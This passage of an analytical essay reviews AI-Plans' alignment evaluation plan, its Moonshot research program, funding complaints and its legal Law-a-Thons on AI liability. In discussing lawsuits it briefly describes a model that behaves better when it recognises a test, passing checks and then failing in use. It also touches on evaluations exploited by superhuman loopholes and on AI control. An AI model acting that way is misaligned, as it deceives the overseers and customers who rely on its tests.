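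A commenter on LessWrong thought the plan was in some ways better than the AI companies' own, because the companies neglect theory and don't try hard enough to break their evaluations. But the commenter doubted that anything like current methods could produce a robust evaluation, since a superintelligence will find loopholes that the best human researchers missed. Kumar agreed, and said this was why the plan is ultimately a tool for getting useful theory done faster, and why he wanted new kinds of evaluation, such as AbliterationBench.

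The commenter also said the plan ignores the companies' intention to align weaker models first and use them to help align stronger ones. Kumar called this "horseshit". He said what he had read of the "superalignment" paper was basically a way to get better synthetic training data while making employees and recruits feel good about safety. The commenter didn't think much of the companies' approach either, but replied that a rival plan should at least explain what is wrong with it.

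I think Kumar gave up something useful here. If people can align AI systems in small steps, each evaluation only has to withstand a model slightly more capable than the last trusted one, and the trusted model can help attack the evaluation. That would partly answer the worry about superhuman loopholes. There may be good reasons to think this would fail, but Kumar didn't give any.

Kumar also raised the problem that he had no standard for when an evaluation counts as red-teamed. Most evaluations don't define exactly what they measure, so it is hard to say whether an attack has succeeded. This makes his demand for specific tests more important, because nobody can show that a model got a high score without deserving it until the test's designers say what a high score is supposed to mean.

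### Tests of values and tests of ability

The meta plan assumes that a good test speeds up progress on whatever it measures. Kumar applies the same reasoning to tests of ability and concludes that they are harmful. In his view, public benchmarks such as FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam help companies see which algorithms deserve more computing power, so making one "reduces all of our lifespans". He expected people to reply that nobody knows for sure what helps alignment, and he answered that uncertainty doesn't make everything equally likely to help. (He also suspected that AI control, which tries to limit the harm that a misaligned model can do, raises the risk of disaster, because it won't work on superhuman systems and meanwhile makes misaligned ones more profitable.)

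His answer is fair, but a better reply is that judgements about safety currently depend on knowing what models can't do. A model that can't carry out a serious cyberattack won't cause harm that way even if its values are bad, but testing is the only way to know that it can't. Companies can also write private tests to guide their research, so doing without public ones might slow them down less than Kumar hopes.

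Still, if limited abilities are the main reason to believe a model is safe, that reason weakens as models become more capable, and better alignment evaluations would have to replace it.

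## 2025 and 2026: training researchers, seeking funds and turning to lawyers

In the summer of 2025, AI-Plans tried to recruit people to invent alignment methods. Its Moonshot Alignment Program offered five weeks of part-time research on the hard part of alignment. Nearly 300 people applied and about 15 took part.

### The Moonshot Alignment Program

AI-Plans planned to run the program from 2 August to 6 September. *Announcing the Moonshot Alignment Program* (2025) lists four tracks, plus an open one for ideas that fit none of them:

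- Agent foundations theory studies mathematically what goal-directed agents are and how they come to have values.
- Applied agent foundations builds agents based on that theory and tests them.
- Neuroscience-based alignment looks at how the brain encodes values and tries to design AI systems that do something similar.
- Preference optimisation tries to improve on existing ways of training models on human judgements, so that the values go deeper and still hold in larger models.

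One of the mentors, Abram Demski, works on tiling, a problem in agent foundations. Suppose an AI system designs a more capable successor, which designs another, and so on. The first system can't check everything its successor will do, because then the successor would hardly be more capable. For its goals to survive down the chain, it needs some general reason to trust the successor. A mathematical proof, which seems the obvious candidate, doesn't straightforwardly work if the successor relies on the same kind of proof, because a consistent formal system that includes arithmetic can't prove that its own proofs are always reliable.

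Applicants sent a CV, answered fifteen timed questions on their chosen tracks, then formed teams and proposed a project. *Directly Try Solving Alignment for 5 weeks* recommends teams of three to five, with each member working at least ten hours a week. AI-Plans intended to end with an online poster session and job fair, which would be free for participants and cost other visitors €10. An organisation could buy a booth for €200 or a fifteen-minute talk for €2,000.

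While looking for money to pay himself and the other organisers, Kumar had predicted more than 200 sign-ups and more than 50 talented people working on the hard part of alignment. The program drew 298 sign-ups. About half were from people with PhDs, and some were from senior engineers and researchers at Nvidia, Meta and other large companies. But Kumar wrote in *Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program* that the program started two weeks late and in some disorder, and that only about 15 people took part, enough for three to five teams.

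His review describes what he learned and who he met, but mentions no finished research from any team. At least one team was getting on well, since Kumar found he was interrupting when he joined its call, which delighted him.

### What went wrong

Kumar puts most of the blame on himself. AI-Plans had announced the program late and promised personal feedback to the first 300 applicants, which would take 75 hours at fifteen minutes each. He had expected to delegate the work to more technical colleagues, but it also required clear writing, a sense of what alignment research needs, and several free hours a day, and nobody else on the team had all of these.

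A teammate then built software to help rank the applicants with a Bradley-Terry model, which estimates a strength for each applicant from a reviewer's choices between pairs. Under this model, an applicant with a strength of 3 would be preferred to one with a strength of 1 in three out of four comparisons. Kumar suspected that the software was too complicated, but he didn't want to discourage a volunteer. Fixing the software took several days, and reviewing by hand was faster.

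The research guides also took much longer than he expected. They were meant to explain what researchers had tried on each track and where they were stuck, but even a high-level guide required a lot of reading and new mathematics. Kumar has complained elsewhere that explanations of agent foundations use analogies instead of plain statements, and that the subject doesn't require this, but his trouble with the guides suggests that the subject's difficulty is at least part of the reason.

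Next time, he planned to allow at least three months to prepare, start from a simple reading list, ask experienced researchers for help earlier, and promise feedback to only the first 50 applicants. In a comment, he also considered selling feedback to another 50 for $10 each. He replaced the team's weekly progress meetings with individual calls and recruited two more technical people, Gurkenglas and Roman Malov, who point out flaws in his ideas.

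A reader suggested a simpler fix: starting on time and either dropping the feedback to rejected applicants or sending it a month after the program. This seems right, because the feedback, though kind to those applicants, delayed the program for participants.

Kumar calls his mistakes largely fixable and points out that the first evaluation hackathon was also disorganised, while the second went well. But even a punctual program would probably have struggled, at least on the theory track. Vanessa Kosoy, who leads a mathematical research agenda on alignment, had told him while he was preparing the program that five weeks was short and that progress takes at least four months, though people who already know the relevant learning theory can get going sooner. Cole Wyeth, another mentor in the program, described a paper that took a quarter of Wyeth's time for a year. That is about 520 hours on a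 forty-hour week, whereas the program asked each participant for at least 50.

Kosoy also suggested a more realistic measure of success, which was that someone would write a useful post afterwards and say the program got them started. That would have been a good aim for five weeks, but it was much more modest than the announced aim of finding methods with strong evidence that they will scale to superintelligence.

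### Who gets funded

The organisers were volunteers, and Kumar once wrote that he had earned more in about three months at a call centre than in over two years of AI safety work. He sees this as a sign that funders reward credentials and in-group status over merit, so that the same people keep getting money or recommending each other for it. He prefers venture capitalists, who he thinks at least ask clear questions, such as how a company will make money and what proof it has. He says safety funders also want applicants to use a certain language but pretend that they don't. When a commenter asked what this language was, Kumar said he wasn't sure, and that he would write better applications if he knew.

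Kumar has said, without offering figures, that the average AI safety funder does more to speed up AI capabilities than to make AI safe. When asked whether he meant a private donor, a charity or something else, he jokingly said he meant the average of them all.

AI-Plans' own history is mixed evidence for the milder complaint. Austin Chen declined to fund the site in 2023 because it lacked users, a reason unrelated to credentials. AI-Plans also sometimes relies on credentials itself. It advertises its events by the employers and degrees of the people who sign up, and when Kumar drafted criteria for the judges of the first evaluation hackathon, he ideally wanted them to have several influential papers or a research job at a significant lab. He had a good reason, since judging a stranger's ability directly takes a long time, and funders with hundreds of applications have the same reason.

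Kumar's main proposal is to make applications anonymous. A commenter objected that track records are important evidence, and that a funder who has already read an applicant's paper will recognise it even with the names removed. The objection is serious. Anonymity would help a talented newcomer, but it would also hide whether a team has delivered several times or never.

He also wants applicants to make specific predictions about what their work will achieve, which funders would later check. The same commenter preferred to look at what a group did in its last few months or years and assume the next few will be similar. The commenter asked why anyone should believe a group's predictions if it has no comparable record. Fixed predictions might also discourage researchers from dropping a plan when they find a better one. If a funder wants a particular product, such as a database of papers, the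 two sides can write it into a contract.

But a funder could let a group change course freely and still learn a lot from how its forecasts turned out. Kumar's forecast for the Moonshot program, for example, separates what AI-Plans does well (attracting applicants) from what it did badly (running a research program).

His pitch for that program ran to a few paragraphs, and he asked what a funder could need beyond that and a call. A funder could reasonably have asked who would read 300 applications. Some application forms are long because they cover questions like this.

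Kumar later came to favour retroactive funding, in which donors pay for completed work that they would have funded in advance had they known the result. Donors don't have to guess which project will succeed, and he thinks finished work is easier to judge anonymously. But they still have to decide whether the work was good, and the December 2023 judges often disagreed about that. Researchers must also support themselves until they are paid, so the method suits people with savings better than people in Kumar's position.

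Kumar complains that AI-Plans spent many hours on an application to Nonlinear, which advertised that it would pass applications on to more than 50 donors. He had to email to confirm that it had arrived, received no questions from donors, and learned that a reply might take six weeks or six months. As far as he knew, no donor ever saw it. Nonlinear couldn't control how quickly donors answered, but it could have acknowledged the application and been clearer that the wait was uncertain. Kumar has also accused BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, of false advertising, without giving an example.

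He has been more willing to revise his views on recruitment. Under the heading "Prestige Maxing is Killing the AI Safety Field", he accused programmes of choosing people who look good over people likely to solve alignment. He later said this may happen less than he had thought, and that organisations do take unusual recruits who do well but are bad at publicising them. On this view the problem is partly publicity, which Kumar says is also AI-Plans' weakness.

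### The Law-a-Thons

AI-Plans probably held its first legal event in early 2024, while it was also rebuilding its website. *AI Law-a-Thon* invited lawyers to spend a day looking for recent technical advances that make new policies possible. Its example was machine unlearning, a technique meant to make a trained model forget particular data, which might support a stronger right to be forgotten. Participants would pick a proposal, debate it in pairs, swap sides as in the critique-a-thons, then write either a draft policy of up to five pages or a case against having one.

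A commenter called this the wrong path, arguing that using copyrighted work or personal data without permission is already illegal, whatever the technology can do. That overstates how settled copyright law is on AI training, but the commenter had noticed a real risk in the format. People who start from what a new technique can do may treat an existing right as something that has to wait for the technique.

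The second event was more ambitious and more adversarial. It took place on 25 and 26 October 2025, online and at the London Initiative for Safe AI, a research centre. The co-organiser, Katalina, who works in the technology industry, wrote in *AI Safety Law-a-thon* (2025) that each team would pair a lawyer with a technical AI safety researcher and prepare a risk assessment for a "counter-suit" against a big AI company.

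Suppose an insurer uses an AI model to decide claims, and the model wrongly rejects thousands of them. The policyholders sue the insurer, which then tries to recover its losses from the model's developer. To succeed, it has to show that the fault was in the model and that the insurer couldn't reasonably have found it. The researcher's job was to explain in plain language how such faults arise. The lawyer would also learn which documents to demand, such as records of the developer's red-teaming.

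Some of the suggested faults fit this task well. For example, a model that behaves better when it recognises a test could pass all of an insurer's checks and then fail in use, and the insurer could fairly say it had no way to know. Another suggestion, "RAG drift", is weaker. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model looks up documents before it answers, and its answers can get worse as the documents change. But the customer often chooses and maintains those documents, so a developer would have an easy defence.

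More than 45 lawyers signed up within two days, though Katalina had expected mostly law students. Researchers were harder to find, and the event still needed at least 40. The event page, also called *AI Safety Law-a-thon*, lists five advisers who would review the teams' work. They included Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who had judged the December 2023 critiques, and Yelena Ambartsumian, whose law firm evaluates contracts with AI suppliers.

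A commenter with a legal background asked why busy professionals would give up a weekend for this, and worried that without a reading list it would be a pleasant social event that got little done. Katalina replied that most of the lawyers came through professional contacts and networks, and that confirmed participants would receive preparatory materials. The reply addresses the doubt about attendance better than the one about results. AI-Plans has not announced any lawsuit or renegotiated contract from the weekend.

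### Can better lawyers make AI safer?

Kumar told researchers that the event could cut the money going to OpenAI and other leading companies by billions of dollars and increase investment in safety. He says that a business signing an enterprise contract with OpenAI takes on almost all the liability. He argues that lawyers who understood the risks would negotiate better terms, choose a supplier that accepts more liability, or sue when something went wrong. AI companies would then face higher costs, find it harder to raise money for training, and have a reason to spend more on safety.

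The claim about contracts is broadly plausible, since software suppliers commonly limit their liability to customers. But a contract binds only the parties who sign it, so a stranger harmed by the model may be able to sue the developer directly.

Negotiation is harder. Kumar says that OpenAI very rarely negotiates, so a customer's main leverage is to switch to a competitor, which works only if the competitor offers better terms. Some customers could also do without AI. A senior person at a rail company asked Kumar whether an AI agent could copy data from a customer database into a spreadsheet, which ordinary software does more cheaply and reliably. Advising such customers to use ordinary software would take some revenue from AI companies, though it has little to do with alignment.

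Lawsuits could move more money, but customers may lose them because they have to prove that the model caused the harm, and not their own instructions, data or lack of supervision. Kumar hopes the cases will change legal precedent. A badly prepared case can instead give AI companies a ruling to cite against the next customer.

Even successful negotiation might not reduce investment in AI by much. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing its user a loss of $20 million, an expected cost of $200,000. An informed customer will pay $200,000 more for the model if the contract moves this risk to the developer. The higher price covers the developer's expected cost, so AI companies lose money only if customers had been overlooking the risk. Katalina suspects they have, because law firms mostly check privacy and intellectual property clauses and don't ask whether a model's behaviour might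 change six months after signing.

The best part of Kumar's argument is that moving the risk to the developer can still improve safety. If the developer has to pay for losses, spending $50,000 to halve the chance of one would save it $100,000. If the customer bears the risk, the developer gains nothing from the improvement unless customers can see it and will pay for it.

However, the developer will choose the kind of safety that prevents lawsuits. It might reduce wrong answers, restrict risky uses, or take out insurance, none of which requires progress on the hard part of alignment.

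A commenter on Kumar's invitation made the related objection that AI safety researchers mostly worry about human extinction, and discussing legal liability for that makes little sense because nobody would be left to sue. Even a disaster that left most people alive could cost far more than any company owns, and once damages are large enough to bankrupt a company, the threat of larger ones doesn't deter it any further.

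Some legal proposals try to deal with this. Adam Jones, who compiled a list of tools for regulating AI, published a reader's suggestion to add greater liability to third parties and compulsory insurance. The reader pointed to proposals for strict liability for catastrophic risks, including one by Gabe Weil. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. Courts could also charge extra for near misses. If an accident did $1 million of damage but had a one in 10,000 chance of doing $1 trillion, a court could add $100 million, the expected damage from the larger disaster, while there was still someone to pay it.

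So liability can reach extinction risks indirectly, if smaller accidents come first and courts can recognise them. But this would probably require new law, and it protects the public in general. Teaching company lawyers to negotiate contracts does neither. (California's suit against OpenAI, which the Los Angeles Times reported in November 2026, is a different kind of case again, because a state is alleging danger to the public and not a customer trying to recover a loss.)

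Kumar also expects the legal work to produce better warnings. Companies that keep fuller logs of what their AI systems do are more likely to notice a small failure before a large one. Lawsuits can also force developers to hand over documents that outside evaluators never see. These effects don't depend on winning much money and may be the most useful thing the project could achieve.

He objects to AI control because he thinks it makes misaligned systems more profitable. Fairer contracts and better logs might have the same effect, since they would make AI safer for businesses to buy. If so, his objection should apply to the legal courses too.

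### Courses for company lawyers

Kumar wants the courses to teach lawyers at businesses that buy AI how to sue AI companies more effectively and get better contracts from them. He announced the courses in an undated post, probably from late 2025 or 2026, in which he looked for a co-founder and ranked alignment research well below the legal work. He was willing to drop the courses for an idea of the co-founder's if both agreed it would reduce the risk of disaster more.

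He asked for someone honest, kind and quick to admit mistakes, preferably someone whose self-esteem doesn't depend on degrees or expert approval. He suggested a week's trial and offered $200 to anyone who recommended a person he then worked well with for two weeks. This is at least consistent with his complaints about funders, and a trial week is a better test of a colleague than a CV, but a funder would find it hard to do the same with hundreds of applicants.

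It's unclear whether AI-Plans has settled on law. In comments on his review of the Moonshot program, made around the end of 2025 or later, Kumar said he was writing an explanation of the alignment problem that people could understand without reading anything else. He was also considering more critique-a-thons and reviving the peer review platform.
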